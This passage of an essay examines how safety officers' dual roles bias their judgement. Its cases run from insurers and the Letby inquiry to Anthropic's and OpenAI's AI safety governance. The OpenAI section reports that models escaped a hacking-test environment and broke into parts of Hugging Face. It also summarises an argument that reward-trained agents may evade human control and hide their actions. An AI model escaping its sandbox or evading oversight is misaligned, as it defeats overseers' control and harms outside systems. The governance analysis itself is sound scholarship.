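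In *Murphy v Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona court had to rule on what kind of decision a medical director makes. John Murphy, the medical director of Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Arizona, had refused to approve an operation to remove a woman's gallbladder, although her doctor and her surgeon both thought she needed it. She had the operation anyway, and the surgeon complained to the state board that licenses doctors. The board concluded that Murphy had made an inappropriate medical decision that could have harmed her, and sent him a letter of concern.

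Murphy and his employer argued that the board had no authority over him because he had not examined or treated the woman and was making an insurance decision, which a different state agency regulates. Roylance had made a similar argument about running a hospital. The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed, because the insurer's own test of medical necessity required Murphy to judge whether the operation suited the patient's symptoms and met the standards of good medical practice. He had substituted his medical judgement for the surgeon's, so the board could review his decision.

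The reasoning would not apply to every refusal. If a policy excludes all cosmetic surgery, a medical director who enforces the exclusion may not be making a medical judgement. An insurer could avoid some of this scrutiny by writing more of its refusals into the contract. The decision was also binding only in Arizona, although the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, takes a similar view of refusals to pay for necessary care.

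Licensing matters more in this setting because patients often have trouble suing. Florence Corcoran's doctor wanted her in hospital towards the end of a high-risk pregnancy, but the company reviewing her care for her employer's health plan instead approved ten hours a day of nursing at home. The baby died while no nurse was there. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted that the company had made medical decisions, but held that a federal law on employee benefits blocked the parents' claim for wrongful death. For people in plans like hers, a complaint to the licensing board may be one of the few ways to hold an individual reviewer accountable for a bad decision. A letter of concern is a mild penalty for such a decision, though a doctor may dread the investigation more.

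### Fifty claims at a time

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, another large insurer. Cigna's software compared each bill for certain tests and procedures with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on the company's list of acceptable pairs, the claim went to a medical director to refuse. According to the investigation, these doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once.

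At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. One doctor could do them all in two and a half working weeks.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting and no artificial intelligence, covered mostly low-cost tests and procedures, and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said the reviews took place after patients had been treated, so the system did not deny anyone care.

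That last point makes these refusals very different from the one Peeno described, though a patient who gets an unexpected bill for one test may decline the next. Cigna's better argument is that some refusals need no thought. If a test is never useful for a condition, a doctor who reads the file will reach the same answer, only more slowly. But a doctor would have to read the file to find an exception, such as a second illness that makes the test sensible.

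Cigna's doctors had so little time to form a judgement that it hardly matters here whether the money had biased them. Many states require a doctor's involvement before an insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, and the company had come to use its doctors to put a name on the refusals. The bicycle company could do much the same by having its engineer approve battery designs in batches of 50. She would keep her title and still sign the approvals, possibly with a clear conscience, but she would have lost her influence over safety.

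Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, told ProPublica in 2024 that managers had threatened to fire her for working too slowly when she was checking files that nurses had prepared, some of which contained mistakes. The company tracked how many cases each doctor handled. Cigna replied that it did not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp refusals and expected thorough, independent reviews. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that pressure for speed will tend to make reviews less careful, even if nobody wants more refusals, because speed is much easier to measure than care.

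California has since tried to stop software from replacing doctors. A law in force since January 2025 allows only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and requires them to consider the patient's own circumstances. The second requirement is more useful, because doctors were already submitting the refusals at Cigna.

### The Countess of Chester Hospital

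The most recent British inquiry concerns an unusually high number of newborn deaths at the Countess of Chester Hospital in 2015 and 2016. Juries later convicted a nurse, Lucy Letby, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Her convictions are seriously disputed. Hits Radio's *Lucy Letby* reports that she maintains her innocence and that judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024. The Justice Gap's *‘In summary, ladies and gentlemen, we did not find any murders.’* reports that an international panel of medical experts found no evidence of murder and suggested other causes of death, including misdiagnosis and poor care. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the appeal court, was still considering hers in September 2026.

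The hospital's consultant paediatricians had noticed that Letby was often on duty when babies collapsed. They took their suspicions to the executives, including the medical director, Ian Harvey, an orthopaedic surgeon by training. After more deaths in June 2016, the hospital moved her off the unit and the executives commissioned a review from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health. In early 2017 they told the paediatricians to apologise to Letby. The hospital did not go to the police until May 2017.

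Lady Justice Thirlwall, a senior judge, published the report of her public inquiry on 15 September 2026. She concluded that earlier action could have saved some of the babies, according to *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds* (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, 2026). She described a gulf between the hospital's leaders and its clinicians. *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* (Ham, 2026) reports that she criticised Harvey for seeking to control the narrative, and found that he, the chief executive and the nursing director had obstructed a police investigation and acted to protect the hospital's reputation. The chief executive had trained as a nurse, so all three came from clinical professions.

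Harvey said he had wanted a safe hospital. He admitted to the inquiry that "we got things wrong" (BBC, 2024), and the executives' lawyer quoted him as calling the breakdown in communication with the paediatricians one of the greatest regrets of his career (Thirlwall Inquiry, 2025). A medical director can want a safe hospital and still find it very hard to believe that a nurse is killing babies there. Doubt about an accusation is a respectable reason to delay, but if calling the police would also damage the hospital, he may not be able to tell whether he is delaying because of his doubt or to protect the hospital.

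The executives asked for an outside opinion, which is the usual remedy when someone's position may have distorted their beliefs, but it did not help much. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government response to the Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026), the inquiry found that the Royal College should have known from the start that this was a matter for the police. The reviewers' notes apparently recorded that they had considered abandoning the review and starting again, but Harvey denied in the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) hearings that they had told him this. An outside opinion helps only if the experts are asked the right question, and a review of how a unit runs is a poor way to find out whether one member of staff is harming patients.

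The dispute over Letby's guilt complicates this. In their *Written Closing Submission of Senior Management Team* (2025), the executives asked Thirlwall to pause her inquiry until the Criminal Cases Review Commission had decided on Letby's case. She continued, and did not examine whether the convictions were sound. If Letby is innocent, the executives may have been right to doubt the accusation, and calling the police earlier would not have saved babies from a murderer. But babies would still have been dying at their hospital for some other reason, possibly poor care, which is also a medical director's responsibility. Thirlwall's criticism of how the executives handled the suspicions depends less on the verdict, because in her view suspicion alone should have led them to protect the babies.

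Her main remedy is therefore a one-page protocol, set out in the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Recommendations*, for managers who hear that a health worker may have deliberately harmed a patient. A manager would have to act at once on any concern that a colleague raised in good faith, even if the manager did not believe it. The first step would probably be to move the suspected person away from patients. The only exception would be a concern that was obviously irrational or malicious, and the manager would have to record that judgement.

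A rule like this works whether the executive has sincerely stopped believing in the danger or is only pretending to, so nobody has to find out which. Boisjoly's objection to launching in the cold would have stopped Challenger under a similar rule. But false alarms also trigger it. Hospitals will move some innocent nurses because of a colleague's mistaken suspicion, and a company that stopped every launch when one engineer objected might never ship anything. The rule makes more sense where a temporary precaution does little harm compared with the harm it could prevent, as when a hospital moves a suspected member of staff.

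Money plays a smaller part here than in the banking cases. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Training and regulation of managers* points to a strong emphasis on finance in the hospital's annual reports and argues that senior managers should be good at more than controlling money. But the reported criticism of Harvey concerns the hospital's reputation, which a medical director can come to care about even without having a budget.

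Chris Ham, a former board member of several health service organisations, thinks Thirlwall was too lenient with the hospital's board. The board accepted the executives' plan in July 2016, although one non-executive director challenged it. Ham notes that non-executives typically work three or four days a month and rely on the executives for information. If a medical director plays down a danger, a board like this may have nobody else to tell it how serious the danger is.

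### What a licence can do

A licence gives an executive something to lose that the employer doesn't control. In the earlier example, the bicycle engineer would launch at any risk below 4%, twice the level the firm should accept. Suppose a fire would also bring a 10% chance of losing a licence that she values at 50. Her expected loss from a failure would rise from 5 to 10, so she would launch only at risks below 2%, which is the right limit for the firm.

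By the same calculation, licensing fails if months of launch meetings have lowered her estimate from 3% to 1%. Her expected loss from launching is then 0.1, which is still less than the 0.2 she would lose from a delay. Wisheart kept operating even though he could have lost his licence. Harvey, like every British medical director in 2016, also worked under the Roylance ruling. One hospital can't show that the ruling has no effect, because nobody hears about the executives who called the police in time, but no study seems to measure how much the ruling changes what doctors do as managers.

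Fear of losing a licence could also make an executive prefer not to know about problems. Roylance received warnings in letters and conversations that other people could later describe. An executive who discouraged such letters would be harder to punish, unless the regulator treats failing to ask as misconduct. The Privy Council's emphasis on finding out whether warnings are true supports treating it that way.

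Many safety experts have no licence to lose. Most American states license engineers who offer their services to the public but exempt those who work for manufacturers, so the bicycle engineer might well not need a licence. Hospital managers without a clinical background don't need one either, a gap that Roylance's case exposed in 1999.

Britain has been slow to close this gap. In 2025 the government announced plans for a scheme to bar senior managers from the health service for serious misconduct, such as silencing whistleblowers. According to Ham, Thirlwall also wants to stop managers who lose their jobs for serious misconduct from moving to other posts in the service, and to give each manager a personal duty to be candid with patients and colleagues. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators, still described the barring scheme as a proposal in a statement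 issued after her report (PSA, 2026).

Barring is weaker than licensing in one respect, because it removes people only after something has gone wrong and doesn't require them to show that they are fit for a post before they take it. But it would at least apply to managers whatever their original profession. Criminal law already applies to all of them, and it carries heavier penalties. Ham reports that police were investigating possible corporate manslaughter at the Countess of Chester and possible gross negligence manslaughter by three former senior managers. Those investigations were still open in September 2026, a decade after the paediatricians took their suspicions to the executives.

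## Anthropic: who approves a model as safe

A regulator can take away a British doctor's licence for ignoring warnings, but no equivalent body can strike off an executive who wrongly declares an AI model safe. The company's own rules mostly determine who approves a model as safe and who checks that decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its rules in a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. The policy, which Anthropic has revised eight times, is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

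### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists assess the risks and write a draft, and their colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for their joint decision. The officer's duties are to:

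- approve decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the risk assessments;
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources;
- receive and deal with reports that someone has broken the policy;
- decide what the policy means where its wording is unclear;
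- propose changes to it.

Reviewing contracts lets the officer object before a commercial promise makes it harder to refuse to approve a model. If the bicycle company's sales team had to show the engineer every contract with a delivery date, she could object before the company promised that date to a shop. But an officer who approves a partnership in March also has a reason to find the model safe in June, much as a bank's risk officer who voted for a loan has a reason to judge it sound.

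Anthropic's policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, though a duty to approve deployments implies a power to refuse them. It also has no rules like the Basel Committee's on who appoints, pays or dismisses the officer.

### The trust, the reviewers and the staff

The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The trustees are outsiders with no financial interest in the company, and include Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before it sold shares to the public.

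The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major part in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add fairly little to the danger because other companies' models are creating it anyway. The extra approval is sensible, since a company could use this argument to justify almost anything its rivals were doing. But the requirement applies only if someone judges that the argument played a major part, and the officer makes the judgement calls about how to apply the policy.

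The founders also keep much of the power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

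Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to assess the risk themselves.

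Even a compulsory review does not delay a decision. The reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August 2026 report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for this work but, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence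 that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean that readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

Anthropic's staff may be a better check, because they see the evidence first. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report. Anyone at the company can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to an executive who does not answer to the officer. At least one board member receives any complaint about the officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

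These channels are for reporting breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the officer followed the policy but misjudged the risk can only say so in comments on the Risk Report.

### McCandlish and Kaplan

Sam McCandlish, the first Responsible Scaling Officer, was also a co-founder and the chief technology officer. According to the website AI Productivity, he remained chief technology officer after Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, replaced him as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. McCandlish later became chief architect, and Anthropic said he would continue to lead pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Both officers have had senior roles in creating the models whose risks they judged.

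Kaplan probably still holds the post, since Anthropic does not seem to have announced a successor. But his 4 December article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gives his titles only as co-founder and chief science officer.

Kaplan has a combined role. He can apparently refuse to approve a model, which an adviser cannot do, but unlike a veto holder he also has research to deliver. The banking rule against combined roles might not cover him, because a chief science officer doesn't sell anything directly, but new models are what Anthropic sells. Kaplan also co-founded Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November 2026. At that price a 1% stake would be worth $15 billion, far more than the sums involved in any experiment on pay and bias.

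The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff", so Anthropic could appoint someone who isn't also responsible for delivering research without amending the policy.

The company would lose some expertise if it did. In his December article, Kaplan responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the later training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. An officer with a background in compliance might have missed this.

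Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone in Kaplan's position criticises a limit because it is badly designed or because it would constrain his own company. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss figures and said he was keen to develop shared measures, which makes it more likely that he objected to the design.

### When the danger is also the goal

Kaplan's two roles conflict most directly over automated research. Anthropic fears that AI could speed up AI research so much that new dangers appear faster than people can deal with them. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If more computing power and better algorithms normally gave a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the pace would give an 81-fold improvement, because the company would make two years of gains in one.

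But Mowshowitz takes the share prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A chief science officer could therefore welcome progress in AI's ability to improve AI, even though a Responsible Scaling Officer has to treat it as a warning sign.

Anthropic has also found it hard to define the threshold. On 10 February 2026 it said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the threshold two weeks later, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the company has not crossed the threshold even if AI is greatly speeding up its research, as long as overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons.

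Credit Suisse also raised the limits that Archegos had exceeded, so a threshold that keeps changing as a company approaches it deserves some suspicion. The July change is easy to defend, though, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway acceleration rather than steady progress.

The company's next step also counts against the suspicion. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain. A company looking for an excuse could have stopped there. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

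Outsiders may deserve some of the credit, since METR had published its doubts five days before and companies can be liable for what they tell investors in a prospectus. The announcement also leaves it unclear whether the policy requires outside review. The policy requires it when a *model* crosses the threshold, but Anthropic had said that the company had crossed it while its newest model had not. If the wording is unclear, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what it means.

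### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. The promise dated from the first version of the policy and lasted until February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company was to pause if it could not put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

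Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended that commitment on 24 February. The company now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors, such as improving security and monitoring its own AI development, from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The recommendations for the industry are stricter because they require a strong argument that a catastrophe is unlikely, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet them alone.

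Anthropic still promises to delay in two circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will wait until it can show that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks, it will wait until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

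Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a responsible company pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the responsible one will lose its chance to do useful safety research. Kaplan told *TIME* that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

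Whether the argument works depends on how much a company influences its rivals. Suppose a careful company's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's have a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful company pauses, its 1% disappears, but the rival may take less care once it has no safer competitor to copy or keep up with. The pause makes the world more dangerous if the rival's risk rises to 5%, but safer if it rises only to 3.5%.

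But a company at the front of the field also speeds up everyone else, as Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the example, the rival may have reached 3% only because it was chasing the careful company. Anthropic also conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses and reckless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen.

Critics objected to the broken promise as well as to the argument. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that many people had relied on the old commitments in making important decisions. Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic, or defended it in public, because the company had said it would stop. He describes flexibility as the basic principle of the new policy, which makes it harder to say that the company has broken the policy.

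According to Semafor, a board member defended the change by writing that the company should not be tying itself to the mast. The comparison arguably helps the critics, because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing that he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause, made before a company has a valuable model to release, similarly protects it against the effect competition may later have on its leaders' judgement.

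Rules made in advance can still be bad. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had missed one of its own model-testing deadlines by three days, and that its staff had used the time to improve the tests. A promise to pause could go wrong in the same way, with far larger consequences, if the company's definition of a dangerous model were wrong.

### Role conflict or a change of view?

Kaplan gave *TIME* a reason to go ahead despite the risk, but he did not say that Anthropic's models had become safer. The new policy therefore reflects a different view of what to do, and not necessarily of how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic used to ask whether its own models were safe enough, and now it can also ask whether the world would be any safer if it stopped. Unlike Robert Lund before the Challenger launch, Anthropic changed its question openly, by publishing its reasons. It still promises to report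 when it thinks its models pose a serious risk in absolute terms.

Role conflict could explain the change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions to the policy, and the old promise could have halted the research and sales they were responsible for. The timing is also suspicious, because Anthropic had admitted only two weeks earlier that it was struggling to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it could have made the collective-action argument when it first promised to pause.

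But Anthropic could also have changed its view because of what it learned after 2023. In 2023, it could hope that governments and other companies would soon adopt similar rules. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on policies like Anthropic's, as GovAI notes. But by early 2026, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down without help from regulators. A reasonable person with no shares in Anthropic might have given up on unilateral promises too.

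It's also possible that nobody's judgement changed much. Amodei writes that since its founding the company's strategy has been to build advanced AI carefully and use its example to draw competitors into a "Race to the Top" on safety. People who thought it was wrong to build such systems at all had little reason to join. If Anthropic's leaders always believed the world was better off with the company in the race, their support for staying in it is a selection effect, and they might never have kept the promise to pause.

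The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare what people wrote in private before and after they had a valuable model to release. If Kaplan already estimated in 2023 that a pause by one company would do little good, his role can't have given him that view in 2026. If he thought then that it would help a lot, the next question is what evidence changed his mind, and whether the same evidence persuaded people who had no model to release.

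Anthropic already has some of this information from staff comments on each Risk Report. If safety researchers regularly saw more danger than executives did, and outside reviewers mostly sided with the researchers, role conflict would be the more likely explanation for the difference. METR's review provides one such comparison, with mixed results. METR agreed with the company that the risk was low, but was more inclined to think that the models had crossed the threshold.

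Later revisions are also evidence of the leaders' motives. In April, Anthropic gave the trust its powers over outside review, which leaders would have had little reason to do if they were only trying to free themselves from restrictions. But in July it loosened its rules and stopped sharing the full Risk Report with all staff who have regular clearance, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

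### A resignation and a public statement

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, resigned in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, according to the website The State of AI. His description sounds more like a company under pressure than experts who can no longer see the danger. Coxon had spent only months there, so he had little time to absorb the company's outlook, but also little time to learn how its executives made decisions.

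Anthropic's leaders did not dismiss the danger either. The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. AP's *Anthropic CEO warns AI could outpace safety measures within a year* (2026) reports that Amodei gave this warning about advanced AI that month and called for slower development. Coxon and the company seem to have disagreed more about whether to keep building than about the size of the risk.

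These warnings are some evidence, though not strong evidence, that executive posts have not made Anthropic's leaders complacent, because talking about danger has also been good for business. The State of AI argues that for five years, Anthropic's openness about existential risk helped set it apart from its competitors.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticising the company. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed it within a week, including winners of the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers also cited the February decision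 to drop the promise to pause. The statement shows that many eminent people outside the company reject its reasoning, but it can't establish that Anthropic's executives misjudged a model, because most of the signatories presumably had no access to the company's private evidence.

Amodei defended the strategy in his essay on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. He argued that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, but that the industry has to slow down. He believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

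The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if the necessary safeguards were missing, even if its leaders felt confident. Amodei's assurance depends on what those leaders believe, and like the forensic experts, they may not notice their own bias. Outsiders with good access could notice what the leaders miss. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with much the same access as its employees. The company could still overrule them.

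The essay also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. Anthropic had just raised more than $81 billion from its share sale and could afford the pause, but delaying new products in a close race is still expensive. The pause is the best evidence so far that its leaders will accept a commercial loss for safety. The old promise went further because it also covered training. Under the pause, Anthropic can still train stronger models and use them in its own research, where it expects the most dangerous acceleration to begin.

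## OpenAI: safety teams under a research executive

At Anthropic, a research executive helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release. At OpenAI, the leadership makes that decision and a board committee oversees it, while the staff who test its models report to a research executive. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI reorganised those staff, lost several of their leaders, paused training twice, and cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in safety tests.

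### From Sutskever to Jain

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The company publicly promised this work 20% of its computing power but never delivered it, according to unnamed sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Both men left in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety. Sutskever's rank had not been enough to get his team the computing power. But he had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, so he may have lost influence for reasons that had little to do with safety.

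Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024. In spring 2026 Altman stopped overseeing safety directly to concentrate on raising money and building data centres. Safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to a report in The Information cited in Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*.

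On 10 July Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving. Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title expanded to vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. By mid-August a spokesperson was calling her simply "our head of safety".

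If the report about the spring is right, safety was already part of research, and the July change mainly added a layer of management. Jain answers to Glaese, who presumably answers to Chen, who answers to Altman. A warning from Jain about a launch has to go through two people responsible for research before it reaches the chief executive, unless she goes around them.

Heidecke was one of several to leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also lists the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there for less than a year; Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The list doesn't give their reasons for leaving, but if the most worried people were the most likely to leave, any loss of caution afterwards could be a selection effect.

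### Making a model safe and checking it

Heidecke's department worked on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, and also checked whether models had dangerous abilities. In a bank, these jobs would belong to different lines of defence, because the first is part of making the product and the second is a check on it.

The case for putting alignment under a research executive is strong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes applying the company's alignment techniques at more stages of training, including the grading that teaches a model which behaviour earns a reward. A safety team outside research might have to wait for a finished model and then ask for changes a few weeks before launch.

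A shared boss could also find resources faster. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models for bad behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. An executive in charge of both research and safety can provide that computing power without having to persuade another department, but can withdraw it just as easily.

Checking is different because, unlike an engineer under NASA's technical authority, an OpenAI tester who finds a serious fault reports it up a chain that leads to the executives responsible for building the model. The experiments with auditors and forensic experts suggest that this conflict can bias people's judgement even when they act in good faith.

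Glaese now has a combined role, much as Jared Kaplan does at Anthropic. She knows the subject because she worked on training chatbots to follow safety rules at Google DeepMind before joining OpenAI. Nothing public shows whether her new duties have changed her judgement. The memo suggests that OpenAI moved both the alignment researchers and the testers under her. It could have kept most of the benefit by moving the alignment researchers and leaving the testers out.

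### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Nobody seems to have lost their job. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

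OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

In both accounts, different teams now handle the different subjects. The accounts differ on whether the people doing this work still amount to a team, which is partly a disagreement about what "team" means. It matters more whether anyone below Jain has the job of considering all of a model's risks together. Constantin argues that no single team now has that job.

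An incident that July shows why somebody should consider these risks together. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A cybersecurity specialist might have expected the skill, which the test measured, and an alignment specialist might have worried about the disobedience, but the danger came from having both in one model. Jain is in a position to make that connection, but she also has to run a department.

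The timing looks bad because the change came only weeks after the incident, although OpenAI may have planned it earlier. The team's work continued. On 6 August, about a week after the reported disbandment, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. This was the most serious finding it had made under the framework. It is some evidence that staff could still report bad news under the new arrangement, though they may have been using tests and habits inherited from the old one.

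### The committee above the executives

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman led it at first, alongside the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, as Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team*. This put the chief executive in charge of the committee meant to advise the board on his own company's safety.

That September, after a 90-day review, the committee became independent. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, served with D'Angelo and Seligman. According to Peters of The Verge, executives brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee and the full board can together delay a release until executives have dealt with the committee's concerns. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by UNB, that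 the committee's remit ranges from catastrophic misuse to chatbots that harm their users' mental health.

The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its members have no products to deliver, so it is closer to being a veto holder than anyone who works for Chen or Glaese. But it depends on briefings from the executives it is meant to check. The boards of the Countess of Chester Hospital and Credit Suisse relied on their executives in the same way.

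Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics who follow OpenAI's restructuring, sees early signs that the nonprofit is exercising less oversight than the restructuring agreements were meant to ensure, and may lack the staff and access to do more. The group acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private.

There seems to be no public record of the committee delaying a release. OpenAI published four posts about Astra's risks and safeguards between 7 August and 3 September, and none mentions the committee, although Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. This doesn't prove that the committee was inactive. Executives may improve safeguards because they expect the committee to refuse otherwise, as the trader does in the model by Landier and colleagues, so an effective veto may never need to be used. But the public record would look the same if nobody took the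 veto seriously.

### Why Christiano joined

On 9 September Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked at the US government's centre for AI standards. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, and warned that these were rough personal estimates.

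He argues that if AI systems take over AI research, each improvement will also make them better researchers, so progress could become extremely fast. He also argues that companies train their AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could give the agents a reason to evade human control and hide what they have done. Rapid progress would leave people little time to correct this problem and would make a failure far worse.

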